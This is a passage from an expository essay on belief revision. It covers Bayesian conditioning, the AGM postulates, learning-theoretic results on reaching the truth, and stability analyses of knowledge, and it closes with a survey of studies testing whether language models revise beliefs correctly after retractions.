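Conditioning gives whatever the agent learns probability 1, so it matters what counts as learning. The agent that reads the jammed indicator light should condition only on "the light is green", because if it conditioned on "the door is locked", it could never take that back. But it could be wrong about the colour too, and conditioning works the same way whether the reading is correct or not. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher who holds that an agent's evidence is what it knows, takes the special standing of evidence as a sign that Bayesian theory presupposes knowledge.

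A Bayesian can reply that probability 1 only describes how the agent treats a sentence, which requires no more than belief. That is true of the formula, but the formula doesn't explain why the agent should treat this sentence, rather than another, as certain.

Jeffrey's rule avoids the question because it doesn't require the agent to become certain of anything. The agent that glimpsed the door in the dark needs only its new credence of 0.7, not a sentence that describes exactly what it saw. But the rule does not determine whether 0.7 was a reasonable response to the glimpse, so a careful observer and a careless one who both arrive at 0.7 will revise in the same way.

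The rule also does not combine evidence. If a second, independent glimpse also seems to warrant 0.7, applying the rule again changes nothing, although two glimpses should usually count for more than one. The agent has to work out the higher number itself. It could do so by conditioning on a description of both glimpses, but then it would be treating that description as certain.

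## Whether rational revision leads to true beliefs

Like Jeffrey's rule, the AGM postulates do not guarantee that an agent's beliefs are true. They keep its beliefs consistent, but consistent beliefs can be false, and a true input can even lead the agent to replace a true belief with a false one. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the door is locked, rightly believes that the alarm is on, and thinks that the alarm arms itself only when the door is locked. When it learns that the door is unlocked, it wrongly concludes that the alarm is off, even though it has obeyed all eight postulates.

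No rule can prevent every mistake of this kind, but we can ask whether the mistakes last. Kevin Kelly, a philosopher who has worked on this question since the 1990s, finds it astounding that nobody had asked whether the proposed rules are "particularly good at finding true beliefs" (*Kevin Kelly*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of his research). He and others turned to formal learning theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* describes this field as the study of how an agent should use observations to reach correct and informative conclusions. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently founded its computational branch in the 1960s.

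### Settling on the truth

In Baltag and colleagues' version, an agent starts with a set of possible worlds and a set of observables, the propositions it might observe. Both sets can be infinite, as long as their members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. No two worlds make exactly the same observables true, since no data could distinguish such worlds. The agent then receives an endless stream of data, one observable at a time.

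- A stream is *sound* for a world if everything in it is true in that world.
- A stream is *complete* for a world if every observable that is true in that world appears in it sooner or later.

A learning method takes the data received so far and returns a set of worlds, its conjecture. It *identifies a world in the limit* if, on every sound and complete stream for that world, it eventually returns that world alone and never changes its conjecture again. It solves a problem if it does this for every world the agent started with.

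The definition sets no deadline for reaching the truth. The agent may be wrong for the first million inputs, so this kind of guarantee is little help to anyone who has to rely on the agent's beliefs today. Baltag and Smets (2011), in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, also point out that the agent may never know for sure whether it has reached the truth.

Some problems have no solution even by this generous standard. One example is finding out how many stars there are, when the answer may be any finite number or infinity and the observables are "at least one", "at least two" and so on. A method that gets every finite number right must eventually answer "one" if it keeps receiving data for exactly one star. If it then receives data for a second star and no more, it must eventually answer "two", and the data can continue in this way forever. The resulting stream is sound and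 complete for infinitely many stars, but the method never stops changing its answer.

A *universal* method can solve every problem that any method can solve. A belief revision method counts as universal if, for each solvable problem, some prior plausibility order lets it solve that problem.

### Three worlds and two messages

An app checks a house from time to time. It sends the message p when it finds the door locked and q when it finds the alarm on, and otherwise it sends nothing. The agent is certain that at least one of the two is true, which leaves three worlds:

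| World | Door | Alarm | Messages that can arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | locked | off | p |
| t | unlocked | on | q |
| u | locked | on | p and q |

The agent considers t most plausible, then s, then u. The actual world is u, and the messages alternate between p and q. The next table lists the worlds from most to least plausible after each message. Of the worlds that fit the message, natural revision moves only the most plausible to the front, while lexicographic revision moves all of them.

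| Message | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | t, s, u | t, s, u |
| p | s, t, u | s, u, t |
| q | t, s, u | u, t, s |
| p | s, t, u | u, s, t |
| q | t, s, u | u, t, s |

With lexicographic revision, the agent believes the truth after two messages and keeps believing it. Conditioning is just as quick, since p deletes t and q deletes s. With natural revision, the agent alternates forever between believing s and believing t. Each message makes it stop believing the previous one, so it never believes both that the door is locked and that the alarm is on, although it has heard each many times.

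No other prior order would help. Suppose s is actual, so that only p ever arrives. If the agent starts with u ahead of s, it will always believe u, because p is true there too. If the two tie, it will never choose between them. So it must rank s strictly ahead of u and, by the same reasoning, t strictly ahead of u. But then s is the most plausible world that fits whenever p arrives, and t is whenever q arrives, so natural revision never moves u, and u stays behind both.

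The problem arises because the agent receives the truth in pieces. If the app could send the single message "locked and on", natural revision would go straight to u. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) studies what revision methods can do rather than what postulates require of them. It shows that, given suitable inputs, natural and lexicographic revision can both turn a ranking in which all worlds tie into any other ranking. An agent trying to learn about the world can't choose its inputs, so this flexibility does not make natural revision reliable.

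The other two methods also need a suitable prior. If u came first and s was actual, an agent using either method would keep believing u, since nothing it could observe would contradict u. Baccini and colleagues prove that exactly the same priors work for conditioning and for lexicographic revision. When there are finitely many worlds and the agent can compare any two, the prior must rank each world strictly ahead of every other world in which all of the first world's observables are also true. This puts s and t ahead of u. The actual world doesn't have to be plausible at the start, as long as the data can expose a wrong belief. In the example, the agent found the truth even though it had ranked the actual world last.

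### Which methods are universal

The results depend on the kind of data the agent receives. In this table, an "ordinary" prior is well-founded, meaning that every non-empty set of worlds has a most plausible member, as AGM usually requires.

| Data | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Natural revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Universal, but some problems need a prior that is not ordinary | Universal, but some problems need a prior that is not ordinary | Not universal |
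| Sound and complete, and the negation of every observable is also observable | Universal with ordinary priors | Universal with ordinary priors | Universal only for finitely many worlds |
| As in the row above, but with finitely many errors, each corrected later | Not universal | Universal with ordinary priors | Not universal, even for finitely many worlds |

Baccini and colleagues proved the results about natural revision with finitely many worlds, and Baltag and colleagues proved most of the others.

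The proof for conditioning uses an idea that the computer scientist Dana Angluin introduced in 1980. A finite tell-tale for a world w is a finite set of observables, all true in w, such that any other world where they are all true also makes true some observable that is false in w. Once all the observables in the tell-tale have been observed, w is a safe guess, because further data will refute it if it is wrong. A problem has a solution exactly when every world has a finite tell-tale. In the problem about the stars, the world with infinitely many stars has no finite tell-tale. Any finite set of observables true in that world is also true in some world with finitely many stars, and every observable true in the finite world is also true in the infinite one.

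To build the prior, Baltag and colleagues rank each world ahead of all the others that fit its tell-tale, and they show that one can choose the tell-tales so that these requirements are never circular. Once the actual world's tell-tale has been observed, conditioning has deleted every world that does not fit it. True data never delete the actual world, so it ranks first among the worlds that remain. Lexicographic revision leads to the same beliefs on true data, because it ranks the worlds that fit everything observed so far ahead of the rest.

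### A prior with no most plausible world

The number of stars also shows why an ordinary prior is sometimes not enough. Suppose now that the number is finite and that the observables are upper bounds ("at most 0", "at most 1" and so on). The agent can easily end up with the right answer by always guessing the lowest bound it has heard, because a complete stream will eventually include the exact number as a bound.

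An AGM agent with an ordinary prior cannot do this. Before it has any data, it must consider some number most plausible, say 5. If there are really 8 stars, every report it hears will be "at most 8" or a higher bound, and all of these are also true if there are 5. By Vacuity, the agent adds each report to its existing beliefs, so it never stops believing that there are 5.

Conditioning solves the problem if the agent considers larger numbers of stars more plausible than smaller ones, with no upper limit. When it hears "at most 40", it believes there are exactly 40 stars, and if it later hears "at most 12", it believes there are exactly 12. But this prior is odd because, before the first report, the agent believes there are more than 10 stars, more than 1,000, and so on for every number. Any finite set of these beliefs is consistent, but no finite number of stars would make them all true.

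The difficulty disappears if the agent can also observe the negation of every observable, such as "more than 7". It can then list the worlds in any order, with a first, a second and so on. Only finitely many worlds come before the actual one, and observations will eventually rule out each of them.

Negations also help natural revision when there are finitely many worlds. If the app could also report "unlocked" and "off", the agent could start with s, t and u tied. After p it would believe that the actual world is s or u, and after q that it is u. Baccini and colleagues show that starting with all worlds tied and waiting for observations works whenever each world has a finite set of observations that are all true in it and not all true in any other.

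### When some of the data are false

Baltag and colleagues call a stream *fair* if it is complete, contains only finitely many errors, and later corrects each error by including its negation. Conditioning cannot recover from even one error, as in the earlier example of the false report about the lock.

Natural revision fails in a less obvious way. Baccini and colleagues use a problem with four worlds, which can stand for the door and the alarm with all combinations possible. The door is locked and the alarm is off, and the agent starts with no preference. It hears four things and then only repetitions of the last:

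| Report | True or false | Belief with natural revision | Belief with lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm is on | False | on | on |
| The door is unlocked | False | unlocked, on | unlocked, on |
| The door is locked | True | locked, on | locked, on |
| The alarm is off | True | off | locked, off |

The stream has corrected both errors, but the agent that uses natural revision has lost its belief about the lock. The last report leaves it with two worlds that it had never moved, and these are still equally plausible. It receives no more reports about the door, so it never regains the belief.

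Lexicographic revision recovers from a false report that is later corrected because of how it orders worlds. It compares two worlds first by the latest report, then, if they agree on that, by the report before it, and so on back to the prior. Suppose the agent hears "unlocked" and later "locked". The later report already separates all worlds that disagree about the lock, leaving nothing for the earlier, false report to separate. The final order is therefore the same as if the agent had never heard the false report.

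The correction has to come after the error. Suppose a door is locked, and the agent hears first that it is locked and then that it is unlocked. If nobody mentions the door again, the agent will stay wrong about it. The theorem therefore applies only to an agent whose sources eventually correct all their errors.

True information can also cause trouble if it concerns the agent's own beliefs. In an example from Baltag and Smets, a pollster called Charles thinks that Mary will probably vote Democrat. If she doesn't, he thinks it more plausible that she will stay at home than that she will vote Republican. In fact, she will vote Republican. Someone keeps telling him, "Either Mary will vote Republican, or you are wrong about whether she will vote Democrat." This is true every time. With natural revision, Charles first concludes that Mary will stay at home. When he hears the sentence again, he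 no longer believes that she will vote Democrat, so he takes it to mean that she will vote either Republican or Democrat. He finds Democrat more plausible and returns to his original belief. He then alternates between these two beliefs forever. With lexicographic revision, he concludes the second time that she will vote Republican.

### Inductive amnesia

Kelly (1998) had already found a similar weakness in a different kind of problem, in which the agent has to predict how a sequence of observations will continue. Kelly analysed the methods of Spohn, Boutilier, Darwiche and Pearl, and others, and concluded that whether they can reach the truth depends sharply on their details. Under strict versions of minimal change, an agent cannot both remember past observations and predict future ones, a limitation Kelly called inductive amnesia.

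A two-day example is enough to show how it arises with natural revision. An indicator light is either green or red on Monday and again on Tuesday, which gives four worlds: GG, GR, RG and RR. The agent sees the light on both days and expects Tuesday's colour to match Monday's.

1. To expect green after green, it must rank GG ahead of GR. To expect red after red, it must rank RR ahead of RG.
2. Suppose it sees green on Monday. Natural revision moves only GG to the front. If the light is then red on Tuesday, the agent turns to whichever of GR and RR it ranks higher. It still believes that Monday's light was green only if it ranks GR ahead of RR.
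3. Suppose instead that it sees red and then green. It still believes that Monday's light was red only if it ranks RG ahead of GG.
4. To remember Monday in both cases, it would have to rank GG ahead of GR, GR ahead of RR, RR ahead of RG, and RG ahead of GG, which is impossible.

So at least one surprise makes the agent lose its belief about what it saw the day before. The same is true of any other pair of definite predictions for Tuesday. An agent that ranks all four worlds equally will never forget what it saw, but after Monday it has no expectation about Tuesday. Lexicographic revision lets an agent remember Monday and still have an expectation about Tuesday. After a green Monday, it ranks both worlds with a green Monday ahead of the other two, so if Tuesday is red, the agent comes to believe GR.

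### Taking the shortest route

An agent can follow a method that identifies the truth in the limit and still change its opinion many times unnecessarily. Genin and Kelly, in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, therefore also consider how directly a method leads to the truth, in terms of how often the agent reverses its opinion and whether it ever returns to one it had given up. They ask whether this kind of reliability can justify both the norms of belief revision and norms of scientific theory choice such as Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler theories.

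On their definition, one theory is simpler than another if its truth would make the other false without the data ever refuting it. In the three-world problem, s is simpler than u, because if only p ever arrives, u is false but nothing the agent observes will contradict it. An agent that starts by believing u must give it up at some point in case s is true, perhaps after a hundred messages that all report p. If q then arrives, the agent must go back to u. An agent that believes s as soon as it hears p, and moves to u only if it hears q, never has to go back.

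Kelly claims that preferring simpler theories minimises changes of mind in the worst case. This is a reason to prefer them that does not assume the world is simple. Minimising changes of mind is also a reason to start with s and t tied, because the agent then changes its mind only once before reaching u, when it moves from s to u. With the original order it changed its mind twice, from t to s and then from s to u.

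### What the postulates were for

In all these theorems, whether the agent reaches true beliefs depends on assumptions about the prior and the data. The actual world must be among those the agent considers, the prior must suit what the agent can observe, and the reports must be true or be corrected later. None of the AGM or Darwiche–Pearl postulates implies any of these conditions, so an agent can satisfy all the postulates even if every report it receives is false.

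A defender of the postulates can reply that they were never meant to lead to the truth, since Gärdenfors deliberately set truth aside. A payroll database works correctly if it records what the clerks enter and keeps the records consistent. If a clerk enters the wrong salary, the fault is the clerk's. Similarly, logic is not at fault when someone reasons validly from false premises.

The comparison with logic is only partly right, since valid reasoning from true premises always leads to true conclusions, while AGM revision by a true sentence can lead to false beliefs. The reply is still a fair defence of the postulates' purpose, but it is less useful to someone who has to choose a method. Natural and lexicographic revision both satisfy the eight AGM postulates and the four from Darwiche and Pearl, yet in an example with three worlds and two true messages, only one of them ever leads to the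 truth. The postulates can also rule out a method that leads to the truth. In the problem with upper bounds on the number of stars, guessing the lowest bound so far leads to the truth, but Vacuity forbids an agent that started out believing "5" from using this method.

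## Rebuilding knowledge from belief, and the case for keeping it

None of the results about reaching the truth uses a concept of knowledge. If we could define knowledge in terms of belief, revision and truth, the theory would lose nothing by leaving it out, since anyone who needed the concept could define it. The best-developed attempt at such a definition is the stability analysis, which says that an agent knows p if p is true, the agent believes p, and it would still believe p after revising by any true sentence.

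Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed an early version of this analysis in 1969, in response to Gettier's cases. They defined knowledge as justified true belief that no further truth defeats. Rott examined the analysis in 2004, and Stalnaker connected it with AGM revision in *On logics of knowledge and belief* in 2006. The logicians Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets call a belief *safe* if no further truth defeats it.

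### Testing two true beliefs

Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, define safe belief by a plausibility order. A belief is safe if it is true in every world that is at least as plausible as the actual one. Take the original ranking for the door and the alarm, and suppose that the door is in fact locked but the alarm is off:

| World | Rank | "The door is locked" | "The door is locked or the alarm is on" |
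|---|---|---|---|
| locked, on | 0 | true | true |
| unlocked, on | 1 | false | true |
| locked, off (actual) | 2 | true | true |
| unlocked, off | 3 | false | false |

The agent believes both sentences, and both are true. "The door is locked" fails the test because it is false at rank 1. If somebody truthfully tells the agent that the door and the alarm are not both as it thinks, the agent moves to rank 1 and concludes that the door is unlocked. Van Benthem and Smets call a similar case "misleading with the truth". The other belief passes because it is false only at rank 3, and no true sentence can take the agent that far, since every true sentence is true in the actual world, which is at rank 2.

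Andersen, Bolander and colleagues, in *Bisimulation for single-agent plausibility models*, define safe belief as belief that survives any true information. If the language can describe every set of worlds, this agrees with the definition that p is safely believed when it is true in every world at least as plausible as the actual one. Suppose p is false in some world that is at least as plausible as the actual one. Then learning the true sentence "the actual world is one of these two" would make the agent stop believing p.

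Under this test, an agent knows only what it believes more firmly than all its false beliefs. Suppose it correctly believes p, falsely believes r, and holds p no more firmly than r. Because r is false, it is true that p and r are not both true, and an agent that learns this will stop believing p. The two beliefs need not be about related subjects, so someone who is firmly mistaken about medieval history could fail to count as knowing where they parked.

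### Believing that one knows

In the example, the agent does not know that the door is locked. But it believes that it is in the world at rank 0, where it would know this, so it believes that it knows. This fits Gärdenfors's remark that, for the agent itself, there is no difference between knowing something and fully believing it. Stalnaker made the idea an axiom. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge*, set out his system, which contains these principles:

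- What an agent knows is true, and the agent knows that it knows it.
- The agent believes what it knows, and never believes both p and ¬p.
- The agent knows what it believes and what it does not believe.
- If the agent believes p, it believes that it knows p.

With K for "the agent knows that" and B for "the agent believes that", these principles imply that Bp is equivalent to ¬K¬Kp. This means that an agent believes p exactly when it doesn't know that it doesn't know p. To prove this, first suppose the agent believes p. Then it believes that it knows p, so it doesn't believe that it doesn't know p, and therefore can't know that it doesn't. Now suppose the agent doesn't believe p. Then it knows that it doesn't believe p, and since knowing p would require believing p, it also knows that it doesn't know p. Belief is therefore definable from knowledge in this system, whether or not knowledge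 is definable from belief.

Stalnaker himself argued against the stability analysis. If an agent can compare any two worlds in plausibility, stable belief obeys the logic S4.3, which is stronger than S4.2, the logic he thought correct for knowledge. Baltag and colleagues answer him by dropping the assumption that all worlds can be compared. In their models, an agent knows p if it has a true piece of evidence that implies p. They prove that, for basic sentences, this is equivalent to having a belief in p that survives every true input. An agent with true evidence about the lock can know that the door is locked even if it has equally strong but false evidence about the alarm.

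This version has its own drawbacks. The agent's revisions satisfy the six basic AGM postulates but not the two supplementary ones. When the agent with one true and one false piece of evidence learns that one of its two beliefs is wrong, it keeps the belief supported by the true evidence. Gärdenfors's agent could not do that, because it cannot tell which of its beliefs are false. The proof also uses "the agent does not know p" as a possible input, so a definition of knowledge based on it would be circular unless some other sentence could replace that input.

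Mechtenberg (2004), in *The Stability Theory of Knowledge and Belief Revision*, discusses two problems that Rott raised for the stability theory. She concludes that the problems might be a reason to depart from AGM but are no reason to reject the theory.

### Luck, stubbornness and reliability

The stability analysis gives the right answer for the jammed indicator light. The agent believes that the light works and that the door is locked. If it learned that the light had jammed, it would have no view about the door, so the worlds "jammed, locked" and "jammed, unlocked" are equally plausible to it. The actual world is "jammed, locked", so its belief about the lock is true. But that belief is false in the other world, so the agent doesn't know that the door is locked. An agent that had bolted the door itself would still believe it was locked after learning about the light, and could count as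 knowing.

But this answer depends on including the light in the description. If the language mentions only the door and the alarm, and the agent is right about both, then the actual world is at rank 0 and all the agent's beliefs pass the test. By this test, an agent with no false beliefs knows everything it believes, even if all its beliefs are guesses.

The test can also count a lucky guess as knowledge if the agent holds it stubbornly enough. Suppose an agent guesses that the door is locked and ranks every world with an unlocked door as less plausible than all the others. If the guess is right, learning something true will never make the agent give it up. Lehrer and Paxson would exclude this case because they also require justification, but a plausibility ranking doesn't record whether the agent has any.

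In other analyses, the missing condition concerns how a belief is connected to the world. Reliabilists require that the belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Robert Nozick required that the agent would not have believed p if p had been false. Several later philosophers instead require that the agent could not easily have been wrong. They call this condition safety, but it is different from safe belief. The belief based on the jammed light fails Nozick's test, because the light would have been green even if the door had been unlocked.

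We can state such conditions without using the word "knowledge", but we need facts about the light as well as the agent's ranking. We also have to decide which facts matter, because reading indicator lights may be reliable in general but unreliable for this light tonight. Spohn (2024), in *The surplus value of knowledge*, combines Nozick's condition with his own account of conditionals. He concludes that knowledge is more valuable than true belief because it has a particular kind of stability, which differs from the kind in other stability analyses.

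### Misleading truths

The stability analysis also seems to deny people knowledge that they have. In Lehrer and Paxson's example, you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to you, his mother has said that Tom was far away that day and that his twin brother was in the library. She is a compulsive liar, and there is no twin. You seem to know that Tom stole the book. But if you learned what his mother had said, and not that it was false, you would have reason to doubt that he stole it.

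It is natural to say that you know who stole the book until you hear about his mother, and then lose that knowledge. *Defeasible Knowledge*, an Oxford dissertation, explores the idea that people can lose knowledge this way. The stability analysis rules this out, because if learning a truth could make you give up a belief, that belief was never knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* lists misleading evidence that a person does not have among its controversial cases.

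Lehrer and Paxson replied that a truth defeats a belief only if the agent was justified in thinking it false. You had no opinion about what Tom's mother had said, so her statement doesn't defeat your belief. This handles the example, but it makes your knowledge of the theft depend on something irrelevant. If you had good reason to believe that she had said nothing about Tom, her statement would defeat your belief.

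AGM gives a similar result for a worse reason. If you had no view about what the mother would say, Vacuity would require you to keep your belief about Tom after hearing about her statement, as it did with the red lights, so the statement would not undermine your knowledge.

Two other replies weaken the demand for stability. Das (2016), in *Epistemic stability*, requires only that misleading evidence could not *easily* have destroyed the belief. You might then know that Tom is the thief if his mother never talks to strangers, but not if she was about to telephone you. This requirement is more plausible, but it depends on how easily you could have heard from her, which is a fact about the world that your ranking doesn't contain.

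The other reply is to define knowledge as belief with a sound justification, instead of belief that no truth could dislodge. In *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025), an agent knows p if it has true evidence for p that none of its other evidence contradicts. The agent can still lose this knowledge to misleading evidence, but only after getting that evidence. So you know that Tom took the book, but would stop knowing it if you heard about his mother. The agent with the jammed light doesn't know that the door is locked if its justification includes the false claim that the light works. I think this is the most natural answer to both cases, but it requires a record of what evidence the agent has and whether it is true.

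### Three senses of "definable"

Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, ask the question more generally: can any formula about belief define knowledge? They assume that an agent never believes a contradiction and is always right about what it believes. They also assume that it believes whatever it knows and knows what it believes. They then distinguish three senses in which a logic might let us define knowledge from belief:

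- *Explicit definability*: the logic already implies a definition, "the agent knows p if and only if …", where the right-hand side does not mention knowledge.
- *Implicit definability*: the logic leaves only one possible interpretation of knowledge once the facts and the agent's beliefs are fixed.
- *Reducibility*: we can add a definition of knowledge to the logic of belief and derive every law of the original logic, without adding any new laws about belief.

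Explicit definability is equivalent to the other two combined. Whether knowledge is definable in each sense depends on what the agent knows about its own ignorance. In the logic S5, an agent that does not know p knows that it does not know p. The weaker logic S4.4 requires this only when p is true.

| Logic of knowledge | Explicitly definable | Implicitly definable | Reducible to belief |
|---|---|---|---|
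| S5 | No | Yes | No |
| S4.4 | No | No | Yes, as true belief |

The second row also holds for every weaker logic of knowledge, given the same logic of belief.

Knowledge in S5 is implicitly definable because the agent knows p exactly when p is true in every world where it would have the same beliefs. But no formula about belief expresses this. Halpern and colleagues prove it with three worlds, which we can describe as follows:

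- In world 1, the door is locked and the agent believes it is in world 1.
- In world 2, the door is locked and the agent believes it is in world 2.
- In world 3, the door is unlocked and the agent wrongly believes it is in world 2.

In world 1, the agent knows that the door is locked, because it has the same beliefs in no other world. In world 2, it doesn't know this, because it has the same beliefs in world 3. Yet every sentence about the lock and the agent's beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs, has the same truth value in worlds 1 and 2, so no such sentence can define knowledge.

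In S4.4, knowledge can be reduced to true belief. If p is true but the agent does not know it, then the agent does not believe p. It is aware of this, so it knows that it does not know p. If p is false but the agent believes it, the agent wrongly thinks that it knows p, which is possible in S4.4 but not in S5.

This shows that the laws of S4.4 are too weak to distinguish knowledge from true belief, not that the two are the same. Halpern and colleagues take this to suggest that neither S4.4 nor any weaker logic is the right logic of knowledge. Stalnaker's principles have the same weakness, since true belief satisfies all of them, even though he surely did not intend lucky guesses to count as knowledge.

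S5 avoids this problem, but its requirements for knowledge are too strong. Halpern and colleagues count a true belief as lucky if the logic would also have allowed it to be false, and they describe S5 knowledge as belief that cannot be lucky. An agent with such knowledge can never wrongly believe that it knows something, because whenever it does not know p, it knows, and therefore believes, that it does not. The agent that read the jammed light makes this mistake. Baltag and colleagues report that almost all philosophers reject the principle that an agent always knows when it does not know something.

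Halpern and colleagues prove that S5 knowledge is not reducible to belief and justification together if no axiom connects the two. Defining such knowledge as justified true belief therefore requires an axiom that relates justification to belief.

None of these theorems rules out the stability analysis, because they concern what an agent believes now, whereas stability depends on how the agent would revise those beliefs. Andersen and colleagues show that two agents can have the same beliefs and the same S5 knowledge, yet after learning that p₁ is false, one believes p₂ and the other believes p₃.

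### Williamson's case for starting with knowledge

Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that knowledge is basic, and that belief should be explained in terms of knowledge rather than the other way around. He also holds that knowledge explains action better than belief does, and that an agent's evidence consists of what it knows.

Williamson's case for treating knowledge as basic starts from the failure of attempts to analyse it since Gettier. He adds that a concept can be useful and well understood without a definition in simpler terms. Seeing that the door is locked and remembering that it is locked are both ways of knowing it, and neither is possible if the door is unlocked. Williamson therefore regards knowing as a state of mind in its own right, the most general one we can have only towards truths. Knowing something implies believing it, but knowledge isn't belief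 with something added. By belief he means outright belief, which Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, contrasts with a degree of belief.

A belief theorist can accept all this and still leave knowledge out. If knowledge has no definition, we can't recover it from a theory of belief, but that matters only if we need knowledge for something. We can study whether a belief is true, stable, or reliably formed without claiming that these properties amount to knowledge. The definability theorems don't settle the matter either. S5 knowledge can't be reduced to belief, but Williamson rejects S5 because he denies that people who know something always know that they know it.

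His second claim is more challenging, because it gives knowledge a role in explaining what people do. A burglar spends all night searching a house for a diamond, despite the risk of being caught. Williamson thinks "he knew there was a diamond in the house" explains this better than "he truly believed it". Suppose the burglar believed it only because somebody had told him that the diamond was under the bed, when it was in a drawer. His belief that there was a diamond in the house was true, but he would probably have given it up and left after looking under the bed. Knowledge is less vulnerable to this sort of discovery, so it makes a long search more likely.

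The belief theorist can explain the difference by the burglars' rankings:

| Burglar | Most plausible | Next | Least plausible | After looking under the bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had only the tip about the bed | under the bed | not in the house | in a drawer | gives up |
| Saw the owner bring the diamond home | under the bed | in a drawer | not in the house | keeps searching |

Of the two burglars, only the second has a safe belief that there is a diamond in the house. But we can explain why the second burglar keeps searching without appealing to truth or knowledge. A third burglar who trusted a horoscope, and had the same ranking as the second, would search just as long, even in a house with no diamond.

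Williamson's explanation is still more useful to an observer who can't see the rankings. Someone who learns that the burglar knows about the diamond can infer both that he will probably persist and that there is something to find. To infer the same things from the burglar's belief, the observer would also need to know how he would respond to setbacks and whether he was right. So the example supports keeping "knows" as a convenient summary, but not the claim that a full account of the burglar's behaviour needs it.

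Williamson's third claim, that evidence is what one knows, rests on three premises:

1. Evidence consists of propositions, because we use it to rule out hypotheses and to judge how probable they are.
2. Only known propositions can do this properly. If false propositions counted as evidence, evidence could rule out the truth. Justified true beliefs are not enough either. Suppose an agent has found the alarm on every night for a month and correctly infers that it is on tonight. If that inference counted as evidence, the agent could use its own prediction to support the theory that the alarm is always on.
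3. All knowledge can do this, because whatever an agent knows can rule out hypotheses that conflict with it.

The belief theorist accepts the first premise, since AGM inputs are sentences too. The second premise raises two real problems, but neither requires a concept of knowledge. We can stop the agent counting its own prediction as an observation by recording which beliefs it inferred and which came from observation, as Pollock and Gillies do. False observations are harder because a revision rule can't exclude them. An agent that misreads the light as green can't tell that it has misread it. Williamson accepts that agents are not always in a position to know what their evidence is. So his standard can help an observer judge whether an agent had good evidence, but the agent can only follow what it takes its evidence to be.

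As for the third premise, Levi gave full belief the same role: an agent rules out the alternatives to whatever it fully believes. This description of the agent's reasoning applies equally well whether the agent is right or wrong. To say which of two agents has mistakenly ruled out a real possibility, we have to compare their beliefs with the facts, but that requires only the concept of truth.

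## How language models revise beliefs stated in a conversation or a memory

Researchers have begun to test whether language models follow the rules of belief revision. Most of them judge what a model believes by its answers. If a model answers "locked" when asked about a door, they count it as believing that the door is locked. This method suits a theory without a concept of knowledge, since an answer doesn't have to be true or justified to count as a belief.

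A model's answers are an incomplete measure of its beliefs. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) counts a belief as updated when the model's output changes, and acknowledges that this ignores changes in the underlying probabilities. A model whose probability for "locked" falls from 95% to 55% may still give the same answer. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* therefore tracks the probability that a model gives to the correct answer during a game of Twenty Questions, and finds that Qwen3 models struggle to update. An agent might also answer that the door is unlocked but then use a software tool as if it were locked, so *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) examines tool calls as well as stated answers.

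### Taking back a reason

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested what models do when someone withdraws a reason for a conclusion. In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B, then the user withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer should still be B, who also has the highest score. In half of the cases, a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

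A user who removes one basic sentence is performing contraction on a belief base, and the model has to work out what follows from the remaining sentences.

The researchers tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They also adapted three existing benchmarks: bAbI, which tests tracking of a changing situation, and FOLIO and ProofWriter, which test logical inference. The table shows average accuracy after the withdrawal, with and without a brief written explanation before the answer.

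| Task | First answer | Should stay | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The first row is the clearest evidence, because every model could do the task before the withdrawal. On FOLIO and ProofWriter, many first answers were wrong, so the low scores partly reflect weak reasoning. The pattern also does not hold on bAbI without reasoning, where the models did worse when the answer should change.

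Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the candidate task, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in only 17% of the cases where it should have, but was right in every case where the answer should change. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B was right in 91% and 97% of these cases, respectively.

Some of the written explanations suggest that models mistook a request to give up a belief that favoured a candidate for evidence against that candidate. After the candidate lost priority, these models compared only the remaining candidates, as if losing priority meant disqualification.

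Withdrawing "B has priority" leaves open whether B has it. If B also has the highest score and nobody else has priority, B is the right choice either way. But if A has the highest score, an agent that merely contracts its beliefs can't tell whether to choose A or B. The task treats a withdrawn priority as no priority, so the models did worse in the cases where the right answer depends less on that assumption.

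Instructions helped only a little. In five of the models, a reminder to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points where the answer should stay the same, and a general request to be accurate raised it by 1.4 points. Further training helped much more, raising accuracy by an average of 32 to 53 points when Park and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same kind of task. But training on the candidate task raised accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points where the answer should stay the same, and lowered it on FOLIO by 3.6 points where the answer should change. The models may therefore have learned the task rather than a general way to give up a belief.

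### Adding and correcting information

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) created Belief-R, an early dataset for testing belief revision. They tested about 30 models and found that those good at updating often did worse when no update was needed. In *ReviseQA*, Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona (2025) add and remove facts and rules over several turns, and report that models often fail to stay logically consistent. *DeltaLogic* (2026) makes small changes to the premises of logic problems. Some of the small models it tested kept their old answers, while others switched to uncertain answers or occasionally changed an answer that should have stayed the same.

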